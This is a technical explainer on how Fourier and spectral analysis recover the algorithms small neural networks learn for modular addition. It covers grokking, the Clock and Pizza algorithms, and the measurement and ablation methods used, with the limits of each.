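# Fourier and spectral analysis as a way to recover the algorithms neural networks learn

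## Modular arithmetic, Fourier transforms and what counts as recovering an algorithm

Fourier analysis represents functions as sums of waves. Applied to a neural network, it can show whether the numbers inside the network rise and fall regularly as the input changes. In a few well-studied cases, researchers have used such regularities to work out the procedure by which a network reaches its answers. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a trained network through the computations its parts carry out. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down what those weights compute.

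Much of this research uses modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed modulus p. A clock face works this way with p = 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2. The complete addition table has only p² entries, so a researcher can run a network on every input and compare its internal computations with procedures that mathematicians already understand.

### The task and the network

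In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 113. The network receives a, b and an equals sign, and has to produce the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. For 55 and 71, the answer is 13. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest.

Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 at the number's position and zeros elsewhere. Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 60, and the encoding doesn't indicate that 112 is large or that it is the neighbour of 0. Because the inputs contain no order, any circular order that later appears in the weights came from the addition table. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had used separate abstract symbols, which also carry no order.

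Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. An embedding matrix first turns each one-hot vector into 128 learned numbers. This step is a lookup, because multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column. Four attention heads then move information between positions. Each head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the positions so far, transforms it and adds the result to the vector at the equals sign, which then carries information about both a and b. The 512 neurons of the MLP layer each compute a weighted sum of that vector's entries and replace negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU). Two final matrices turn the neurons' values into 113 scores, called logits, one for every candidate answer c. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

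Some researchers strip the network down further. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study one with no attention:

f(x, y) = Σₘ ξₘ · σ(θₘ[x] + θₘ[y])

Neuron m has one incoming weight θₘ[x] for every input number. It adds the two weights that the inputs select, applies a nonlinear function σ such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by ξₘ, a list of p weights that raise or lower the logits of the candidate answers. The network needs σ because without it each logit would be a term that depends on x plus a term that depends on y. Summed over all input pairs, the logits of the right answers would then equal the logits of the answers that are too high by 1 (mod p), so the right answer could not have the highest logit for every pair.

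### Grokking

Small networks trained on tasks like this sometimes generalise long after they have fit their training data. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on the training examples was almost perfect within 1,000 optimisation steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. They called this late generalisation grokking.

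Grokking depends on the training settings, especially weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero during training. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) describe how a network with too little weight decay only memorises its training examples, one with more generalises after a delay, and one with still more reduces its training and test error together. Nanda and colleagues found that a large enough training set also removes the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

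The end state is what matters for recovering an algorithm. A network that answers thousands of unseen pairs correctly cannot just be looking up its training examples. It must exploit some regularity of the table, but its accuracy alone doesn't establish which one. Power and colleagues found an early hint when they plotted the output weights of a modular-addition network in two dimensions. The numbers formed a ring in which adding 8 to any number gave the next. The delay isn't necessary, since He and colleagues run most of their experiments on the complete table, with no test set and hence no grokking, and still find wave-shaped weights.

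### The discrete Fourier transform

Take any quantity f(a) that has one value for each input number a = 0, 1, …, p − 1. It could be one row of the embedding matrix, or the incoming weights of one neuron. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) compares f with waves that complete a whole number of cycles, k, as a runs once round the loop. Write ωₖ = 2πk/p for the frequency. For each k,

C(k) = Σₐ f(a) cos(ωₖa),  S(k) = Σₐ f(a) sin(ωₖa),

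and the power at frequency k is C(k)² + S(k)². The ratio of C(k) to S(k) fixes the phase, which is how far the wave is shifted along the loop. For odd p it suffices to let k run from 1 to (p − 1)/2, since at whole-number inputs a cosine of frequency p − k has exactly the same values as one of frequency k. With p = 113 that makes 56 frequencies.

The transform loses nothing. Together with the average of f, the C's and S's make p numbers, and they give back the original values:

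f(a) = average + (2/p) Σₖ [C(k) cos(ωₖa) + S(k) sin(ωₖa)]

Every function on p points, including pure noise, is a sum of waves, so finding frequencies in a network's weights is a discovery only when a handful of them carry nearly all the power.

With p = 7, the function f(a) = cos(ω₂a) is an extreme case because its spectrum is a single peak. Its values from a = 0 to 6 are 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90 and −0.22, which do not look much like a wave. To compare them with the wave of frequency 1, we multiply the two entry by entry and add the products, which gives 1 − 0.14 + 0.20 − 0.56 − 0.56 + 0.20 − 0.14 = 0. Frequency 3 also gives 0. Frequency 2 gives C(2) = 3.5, and so a power of 12.25.

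If f is the one-hot vector for the number 3, each sum reduces to one term, so C(k) = cos(3ωₖ) and S(k) = sin(3ωₖ), and the power is cos²(3ωₖ) + sin²(3ωₖ) = 1 at every frequency. The spectrum is flat, so only the phases encode the position of the 1. A quantity that singles out one number must use all frequencies equally. Nanda and colleagues therefore expected a memorised solution to spread across the frequencies and a general one to concentrate on a few.

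Quantities that depend on both inputs, such as a neuron's activation or a logit, need a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which uses products like cos(ωₖa)cos(ωₖb). When the quantity depends only on the sum a + b, these products combine into cos(ωₖ(a + b)) and sin(ωₖ(a + b)).

### Other meanings of "spectral"

The same vocabulary is also used for a quite different kind of analysis, which applies a Fourier transform along a network's layers or along the words of a text. *Language Through a Prism* (2020) filters the representations in the language model BERT by frequency to separate information about single words from information about whole passages. *LLM Hallucination Detection* (2025) treats the vectors at successive layers as a signal in time and uses its frequencies to look for false statements. In this kind of analysis, a high frequency means rapid change from one word or layer to the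 next and is unrelated to numbers on a loop.

The other kind of spectral analysis uses the eigenvalues of a matrix, which linear algebra calls its spectrum. Authors also use the word for singular values. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) takes the ten largest eigenvalues of a matrix built from each attention head. The term is ambiguous even within grokking research. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) measures the "spectral entropy" of the covariance of activations, while earlier work by DeMoss and colleagues gave the same name to a quantity computed from the singular values of weight matrices. Attempts to recover an arithmetic algorithm mainly use the Fourier transform over input numbers, and "spectrum" without further qualification means the spectrum that transform produces.

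### Measuring tools

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how well a proposed formula reproduces a measured quantity. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. Suppose a neuron's weights are cos(ω₂a) + ½cos(ω₃a) on seven points, and the proposed formula includes only frequency 2. The two waves contribute variance in the ratio 1 to ¼, so the formula's FVE is 1/1.25, or 80%. A formula with a high FVE for logits can still give the wrong answer, because the network's answer depends on which logit is largest, and a small unexplained remainder can change that when the top logits are close.

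*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses a related quantity, the "Fourier fraction", which is the share of the variation in the hidden features that depends only on a + b. With p = 113, random features would score about 1/114. A high score doesn't show that the features use only a few Fourier frequencies. A neuron that fires for only one value of the sum scores 1, even though its spectrum is flat.

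To say how concentrated a spectrum is, researchers often use the Gini coefficient, which economists know as a measure of inequality. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six requirements, for instance that moving energy from a large component to a small one must lower the score and that rescaling everything must leave it alone. Only the Gini coefficient met all six. For N non-negative values c₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ c₍N₎ it is

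G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / Σc) · (N − k + ½)/N

The score ranges from 0 for a flat spectrum to 1 − 1/N for a single peak, where N is the number of frequencies. Seven points give only three frequencies, so the maximum is 0.67. With 56 frequencies, it is 0.98.

| Function on seven points | Power at k = 1, 2, 3 | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| cos(ω₂a) | 0, 12.25, 0 | 0.67 |
| cos(ω₂a) + ½cos(ω₃a) | 0, 12.25, 3.06 | 0.53 |
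| One-hot vector for 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The score depends on how it is calculated, and far more on the order of the inputs. The middle row drops to 0.44 if the score is calculated from the square roots of the powers, as Nanda and colleagues do. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports 0.071 for the embedding of a network trained on modular multiplication, and 0.579 for the same embedding when the inputs are reordered to suit multiplication. A flat spectrum may therefore mean only that the analyst chose the wrong basis.

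A linear probe tests whether an outside observer could read a property off a network's internal vectors. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the researcher fits a weight vector w and a constant b to labelled examples, then classifies a new vector x by the sign of w·x + b. Nanda and colleagues' network takes one-hot inputs and embeds 113 numbers in 128 dimensions, where a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the numbers, even a meaningless one. A probe of single numbers is therefore informative only when tested on numbers left out of its fitting.

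Ablation removes or replaces part of the computation and measures how much performance drops. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the usual replacements: zero, the component's average value, its value on another input, or the constant that reduces performance least. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since it may not be a neutral value for the component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) raises the broader concern that almost any replacement gives later layers combinations of values that never occur in normal operation. A drop in accuracy may then result from these unusual inputs and be weak evidence about the part removed.

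Comparing the removal of chosen components with the removal of random ones helps show whether the chosen ones matter more. On the language model GPT-2 small, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses one set of data to pick the five attention heads whose removal does the most damage. It then checks on fresh data that removing them hurts more than removing matched heads drawn at random, over 1,000 draws. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) does the equivalent for frequencies. It ranks them by their power in the first-layer weights, keeps or removes the top k, and repeats the operation with k random frequencies, 20 times per network. It also matters where a frequency is removed. Removing it from the embeddings tests whether later layers use it, while removing it from the logits, after the computation is over, tests only what the output is made of.

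### From a pattern to an algorithm

These tools support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a pattern is present. A stronger claim is that the network depends on the pattern, and a stronger one still is that a stated algorithm predicts the network's outputs and errors. The strongest is a proven bound on the network's accuracy.

The lower part of this ladder follows a distinction from the study of causality. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual, and insist that evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Spectra, Gini coefficients and probes are all evidence of association, which can mislead. Pearce and colleagues describe a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise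 and then switched to memorising even though it had periodic embeddings, so the periodic pattern was not a reliable sign of a general solution.

How well a probe can read information from a network can be a poor guide to whether the network uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but altering those parts did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, altering the corresponding parts changed the answer, though probes could barely read the count from them. The final-layer result may arise because a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

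Only intervention can show that a network's output depends on a representation. Beckmann and Queloz recount a clear example from Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. After probes had located a representation of the board, researchers altered the recorded state of a disc, and the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Even so, an intervention of this kind cannot rule out a whole set of explanations. Two algorithms that rely on the same frequencies, for example, will both fail when those frequencies are removed. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart.

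An explanation of a network's algorithm has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. A common test fits the logits to a sum of terms cos(ωₖ(a + b − c)), each of which peaks at the right answer. If the fit may use all frequencies, success is weak evidence, because a pure lookup table would also pass. A table that assigns 1 to the right answer and 0 to every other is a one-hot vector in a + b − c. Its spectrum is flat, and the full sum reproduces it exactly, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 100%. The test provides stronger evidence when it allows only a few frequencies, and stronger still when the theory also makes predictions about the network's mistakes.

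He and colleagues derive a prediction of that sort. They consider an idealised network with σ(x) = x², equally many neurons at every frequency and evenly balanced phases. Up to an overall scale, its logit for candidate j is

−1 + (p/2)·[j = x + y] + (p/4)·[j = 2x] + (p/4)·[j = 2y]

where all equalities hold modulo p and a bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true, otherwise 0. For x = 3, y = 5 and p = 23 the right answer, 8, gets the highest score, and the formula puts the strongest competitors at 6 and 10, each with half as large a bonus. An algorithm that adds x and y directly gives no reason to expect those two runners-up. Checking wrong answers in this way can separate explanations that agree on every right one.

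That proof applies to a network whose weights satisfy the idealised conditions exactly. The highest standard requires a guarantee about a particular trained network, including the irregularities left by training. A computer can establish that network's exact accuracy by running it on all 12,769 input pairs, which requires no understanding of how it works. A proof is therefore evidence of understanding only if it uses the explanation to reach its bound with less work than checking every pair.

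## Dissecting one network that learned modular addition

A one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113 is an early and unusually detailed case of an algorithm read out of a network's weights. Nanda and Lieberum published a first account, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, in August 2022, and Nanda and colleagues followed with a full paper in January 2023. They trained the network for 40,000 epochs, each a single update computed from all the training pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

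### The algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication. It places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. The number a is at angle ωₖa for frequency k, where ωₖ = 2πk/113. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the network doesn't have to calculate the remainder separately.

The embedding supplies cos(ωₖa), sin(ωₖa), cos(ωₖb) and sin(ωₖb) for a handful of frequencies. This is the easy part, because the embedding is a lookup table and can store any list of 113 values. The attention heads and the neurons then have to produce the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

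cos(ωₖ(a + b)) = cos(ωₖa)cos(ωₖb) − sin(ωₖa)sin(ωₖb)

sin(ωₖ(a + b)) = sin(ωₖa)cos(ωₖb) + cos(ωₖa)sin(ωₖb)

Each identity multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, so this step needs the nonlinear parts of the network.

The output weights then compare the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c:

cos(ωₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(ωₖ(a + b))cos(ωₖc) + sin(ωₖ(a + b))sin(ωₖc)

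For a given c, cos(ωₖc) and sin(ωₖc) are fixed numbers, so the output matrices can store them as weights and this step becomes a weighted sum. The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower if it isn't. The same matrices add up the scores from all the frequencies, and the total is the logit of c.

### Adding 3 and 6 modulo 7

A modulus of 7 is small enough to follow by hand. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6 degrees. The embedding would hold the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (0.62, −0.78) for 6. The identities give

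cosine of the sum: (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22

sine of the sum: (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9 degrees, which is the angle for 2 on the circle, and 2 is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. To score a candidate c at frequency 1, the output weights compute −0.22·cos(ω₁c) + 0.97·sin(ω₁c). Frequency 2 works the same way with all the angles doubled.

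| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the correct answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score only 0.38 lower. Frequency 2 gives those neighbours low scores. Its second-highest scores go to 5 and 6, which score lowest under frequency 1. Adding the two frequencies' scores gives a margin of 1.60. Including frequency 3 as well would raise the margin to 3.5 and give every wrong answer a score of −0.5, the same pattern that a lookup table produces.

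With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency does much worse. Whichever frequency the network uses, some wrong answer lies only 360/113 degrees from the right one and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 14, that wrong answer is the number 8 places away, because 8 × 14 = 112, one step short of a full turn. Nanda and colleagues show how other frequencies rule out such answers. Frequency 35 gives the number 8 places away a score of −0.99. It gives the number 16 places away 0.96, but frequency 52 gives that number a negative score. If the five frequencies that this network uses had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6. A network could also widen a tiny margin by scaling up all its logits, but that takes large weights, which weight decay penalises.

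### Waves in the weights

The Fourier transform of the embedding matrix has large components at only six of the 56 frequencies. Later parts of the network use five of these, the key frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They don't use the sixth, so a large component in the embeddings isn't enough to identify a key frequency.

A two-dimensional Fourier transform of the output logits over a and b has 12,769 components, of which twenty are significant. These twenty are the four products of sines and cosines for each of the five key frequencies.

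The matrix between the neurons and the logits allows a more exact test. Nanda and colleagues multiply the network's final two matrices into one, with a row for each of the 113 candidate answers c and a column for each of the 512 neurons. Ten waves over c, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduce this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its norm. The neurons therefore influence the logits almost entirely through ten weighted sums of their activations. If the proposed algorithm is right, those sums should be multiples of cos(ωₖ(a + b)) and sin(ωₖ(a + b)).

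They are, to a good approximation. For the cosine at frequency 14, the weighted sum of the neurons comes out as

44.6·cos(ω₁₄a)cos(ω₁₄b) − 43.6·sin(ω₁₄a)sin(ω₁₄b)

plus small terms. The addition identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they nearly are. Across all ten sums, a single multiple of the predicted function explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. This is stronger evidence than periodicity, since a network could be full of waves at these frequencies without combining them in the proportions that addition requires.

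The network has 113³ logits, about 1.4 million, across all inputs and outputs. A formula with five fitted coefficients, one for each cos(ωₖ(a + b − c)), explains 95% of their variance. The same five terms would explain only about 9% for a pure lookup table, because its spectrum is flat.

### How the network multiplies

The products of sines and cosines come partly from attention. At the equals sign, each head splits nearly all its attention between a and b, with at most 0.4% left on average for the equals sign itself. The weight on a therefore depends on the difference between two scores, one looked up for a and one for b. In every head those scores follow a wave of a single frequency, and the weight on a is close to

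0.5 + α(cos(ωₖa) − cos(ωₖb)) + β(sin(ωₖa) − sin(ωₖb))

with constants α and β for each head. This formula explains 98% to 99% of the variance in the four heads, whose frequencies are 35, 42, 52 and 42. A head multiplies its weight on a by a vector that it computes from a. When that vector contains cos(ωₖa) and the weight contains cos(ωₖb), the result contains cos(ωₖa)cos(ωₖb).

Only the heads at frequencies 35 and 52 contribute products in this way. The two heads at frequency 42 have opposite attention patterns, so one attends to a as much as the other attends to b. They pass on almost the same vectors, which contain all five key frequencies, so their joint output is the waves for a plus the waves for b, with no products. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these heads compensate by amplifying them.

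The neurons must compute the remaining products. Squaring cos(x) + cos(y) gives 2cos(x)cos(y) along with other terms. The neurons apply ReLU instead of squaring, but its bend at zero also creates product terms. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the fit explains more than 85% of the variance. The outgoing weights also keep the frequencies apart. For example, the 44 neurons that work at frequency 14 contribute almost only waves of frequency 14 to the logits. The network thus runs several nearly separate computations, one for each key frequency, and adds up their results.

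### Replacing and removing parts

To test these approximations, Nanda and colleagues substituted them for the real components and measured the loss. The loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A uniform guess among 113 answers has a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
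| Keep only the terms in a + b within the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five-term formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten weighted sums of neurons | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits raises the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 does no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowers the loss by 70%. This improvement is tiny in absolute terms because the unaltered network is already almost certain of every answer, but it rules out a second solution in the rest of the spectrum that the network also relies on. Removing the ten sums (last row) has a large effect, leaving the network worse than a uniform guess.

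Most of these changes act on the neurons or the logits, so they mainly test what the output is made of. In the one test specific to the attention heads, replacing their nonlinear weighting with a linear approximation lowered the test loss slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷, as expected if the heads simply multiply waves. *Grokking Can Be Steered* adds a test of the inputs, using networks trained on addition modulo 31. Both a standard network and one trained with an altered learning rule depended on a small set of input frequencies, though the altered rule spread the dependence over more of them.

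### Progress before the jump in accuracy

Once researchers know the key frequencies, they can measure how much of the final mechanism was already present in each earlier version of the network. Nanda and colleagues define two measures for this.

Restricted loss is the loss computed after removing everything from the logits except the constant term and the key-frequency terms in a + b. It falls when the wave-based mechanism starts to give good answers by itself, even if other parts of the network still dominate the output.

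Excluded loss, by contrast, is the loss on the training pairs after the key frequencies are deleted. Deleting them does little harm to a memorised solution, which is spread over the whole spectrum, but a network that relies on them fails. A rise in excluded loss therefore indicates that the network has begun to use the general mechanism even on its training examples.

| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
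|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | stays high | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training loss and test loss are both flat while the network gradually moves from memorised answers to waves. During this period, it answers unseen pairs more accurately when restricted to its five key frequencies than it does as a whole. Test accuracy jumps suddenly afterwards, during cleanup, as the memorised part disappears and stops interfering. The Gini coefficients of the embedding and output weights, which measure how sparse the spectrum is, also climb steeply during cleanup, so a researcher who tracked only sparsity would have noticed the change late.

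Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and faster during cleanup. When they trained a network without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never grokked. Moderate dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, also led to grokking in all three runs. An L1 penalty, which pushes individual weights to exactly zero, never did. Theories of training give several explanations for why a penalty on weights should favour waves over memorised answers.

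### Other seeds and settings

Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights ended up with three or four key frequencies each. The specific frequencies depended on chance in training, with one network using 2, 9, 19 and 31 and another using 40, 44 and 53. As in the first network, removing the key frequencies raised the loss, to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases began at different times.

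Nanda and colleagues then varied the modulus, the number of layers, the share of pairs used for training and the type of regularisation. They conclude that every network that generalised with weight decay uses some variation of the algorithm, but the cosine formula fits some networks better than others. It explains 88% to 98% of the logits' variance with moduli of 53 and 109, and 84% to 92% with two-layer transformers. In one network, which was trained on 80% of the pairs and had just two key frequencies, it explained only 63.9%, although the network answered more than 99.95% of the test pairs correctly.

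Networks trained with dropout differed most clearly from the original network. Their embeddings were not sparse in frequency, with Gini coefficients of 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for networks trained with weight decay. At the lowest dropout rate, the cosine formula explained 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits, and accuracy was about 99.6%. A network can therefore do well at modular addition without the sparse spectrum that made the original network interpretable.

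### What the analysis leaves open

The description of the main network is incomplete. For 79 of its 512 neurons, no single frequency explains 85% of the variance, and the test that replaced neurons with polynomials left those 79 unchanged. The polynomials describe what each neuron computes, but they were fitted to its outputs rather than derived from its incoming weights. Other researchers have since argued that networks with similar spectra can run a different algorithm.

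Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the work took a great deal of manual effort, even though the network was tiny and had one well-understood task. Someone had to notice the waves, know the trigonometric identities and then look for them in the weights. Researchers would not have a comparable guide for a task without such well-known mathematics.

Another limitation of restricted and excluded loss is that they depend on the key frequencies of the finished network. They can show in retrospect that the mechanism was growing, but nobody could have computed them at epoch 5,000 without first training the network to the end. To get around this, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. The resulting curves look broadly similar, but the team had no threshold for predicting when accuracy would jump.

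*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* describes a measure that uses only training data. Its experiments include a one-block transformer with p = 113, trained with different update rules from the original. At each stage, the researchers picked eight frequencies from the training pairs and fitted a new output layer limited to them. In all ten runs, this substitute layer became accurate on unseen pairs before the network did. A substitute fitted without the frequency filter lagged behind the network. The early warning thus came from knowing that the solution would consist of a few waves, without knowing which ones.

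### The same analysis in other networks

In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) repeated the analysis on a recurrent network without attention. The network reads a, b and the equals sign one at a time, updating an internal state of 256 numbers after each. After it was trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, the same six frequencies were dominant in its embedding, internal states and output weights. The final state contained the cosine and sine of ωₖ(a + b) with relative errors below 2%.

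Removing frequencies from the output weights had a surprising result. With any one of the six gone, accuracy stayed at 99.4% or higher. Rangamani then removed them cumulatively:

| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

The last figure is what guessing would achieve. Anyone who removed one frequency at a time and measured only accuracy would have concluded that none of them matters. Nanda and colleagues did detect the effect of single removals in the transformer because they measured loss, which rises as soon as the margin shrinks, even if the right answer still comes first. Rangamani's method is also less precise further from the output. In the embedding and recurrent weights, removing one frequency also weakened others, so the cleanest tests are again those on the output.

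Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied modular addition with images in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. Theirs was given pictures of two handwritten letters, with A to W standing for 0 to 22, and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. When each letter always had the same picture, the attention layer contained waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9, and products of those waves dominated just before the next nonlinearity. A diffusion model has no logits that can be used to find the right directions, so Kim and colleagues estimated them by feeding the model the correct picture. Along those directions, the addition identities explained 87% to 96% of the variance.

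They also trained a larger version on 256 different pictures of each letter, which drew the right letter about 95% of the time. To find out when it does the arithmetic, they inserted a wrong letter at different steps of the drawing process, with the amount of noise appropriate to each step. The model could correct a letter inserted early, but never one inserted at step 20 of 50 or later. At about the same step, the spectrum stopped being concentrated on a few frequencies. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the step at which this change accelerated most predicted the step at which correction failed (R² = 0.84). Because the experiment altered the picture and not the frequencies, it shows when the arithmetic happens but doesn't prove that the sum depends on those frequencies.

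In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to do addition as part of a longer task, using sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19", with sums modulo 59. The attention layers find the number assigned to each variable and pass it to the neurons of the second layer, which do the addition. Exoo and colleagues ran this final part alone on every pair of numbers, and it was right 99.94% of the time. The vectors that reach it are nearly the same whether a number appears directly or through a variable, so the network has a single adder for both cases. They give less evidence that the adder works with waves, showing only that the input of one neuron, at frequency 11, closely matches the theoretical form.

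*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a fuller test on an artificial task that poses arithmetic problems in several invented languages. For each language, the network still solved the problems when the researchers kept only five Fourier components of its activations, and its performance collapsed when they removed those five and kept everything else. For subtraction, the components were waves in a − b instead of a + b. The researchers did not run the test on a third operation, picking the larger of two numbers, because its answer depends on the numbers' order by size, not on a sum or difference around a circle.

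## Do networks with the same frequencies run the same algorithm?

Two networks can place numbers on a circle, with the same peaks in the spectrum of their embeddings, and still combine the two input points differently when they add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways of combining the points and argued that fairly small changes to a network's design decide which one it learns. Two later papers, by overlapping teams based mainly at McGill University, examined the same kinds of network and concluded that they all run a single algorithm.

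### Adding angles or averaging points

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Some of the networks learned their attention weights as usual. In others, every attention weight had the same fixed value, so the heads could only add what they computed from a to what they computed from b. Zhong and colleagues studied one network of each design closely, and in both the embeddings formed almost perfect circles.

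The network with learned attention appeared to use the procedure from the previous section, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm because it adds angles. At one frequency, with ω = 2πk/p, its logit for candidate c is cos(ω(a + b − c)). Clock has to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, and uniform attention offers no obvious way to do that. Zhong and colleagues proposed that the network with uniform attention averages the two points instead, and named this the Pizza algorithm. The midpoint is

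½(cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2))

It lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same answer share this line, so the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the far side of the centre, half a turn away. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity, and ReLU neurons can do it approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The midpoint's distance from the centre remains in the result, so the logit is

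|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7 at frequency 1 again. The midpoint of the two points is (−0.14, −0.17), at 231.4 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 462.9 degrees, which is 102.9 after a full turn, and that is the angle for 2. But the midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, so the right answer scores just 0.22. Other pairs with the same answer do better:

| Score of the right answer, 2 | 1 + 1 | 4 + 5 | 0 + 2 | 3 + 6 |
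|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pizza | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The method fails completely when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8. The first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10, but both have the same average position, so the method can't distinguish them. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but modulo 59 the midpoint of the most nearly opposite pairs is only 0.027 from the centre, so a small error elsewhere in the network can change the answer.

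Using several frequencies helps, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Adding a circle at twice the frequency is a more specific remedy, because numbers that are opposite at frequency k coincide at frequency 2k. Zhong and colleagues found such a circle for each of the three main ones in the embeddings of the network with uniform attention. By the end of training, these extra circles mattered little to the output. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while the three extra ones alone gave 16.7%.

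### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas by keeping one circle of the embeddings at a time and deleting the rest. In the network with uniform attention, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%.

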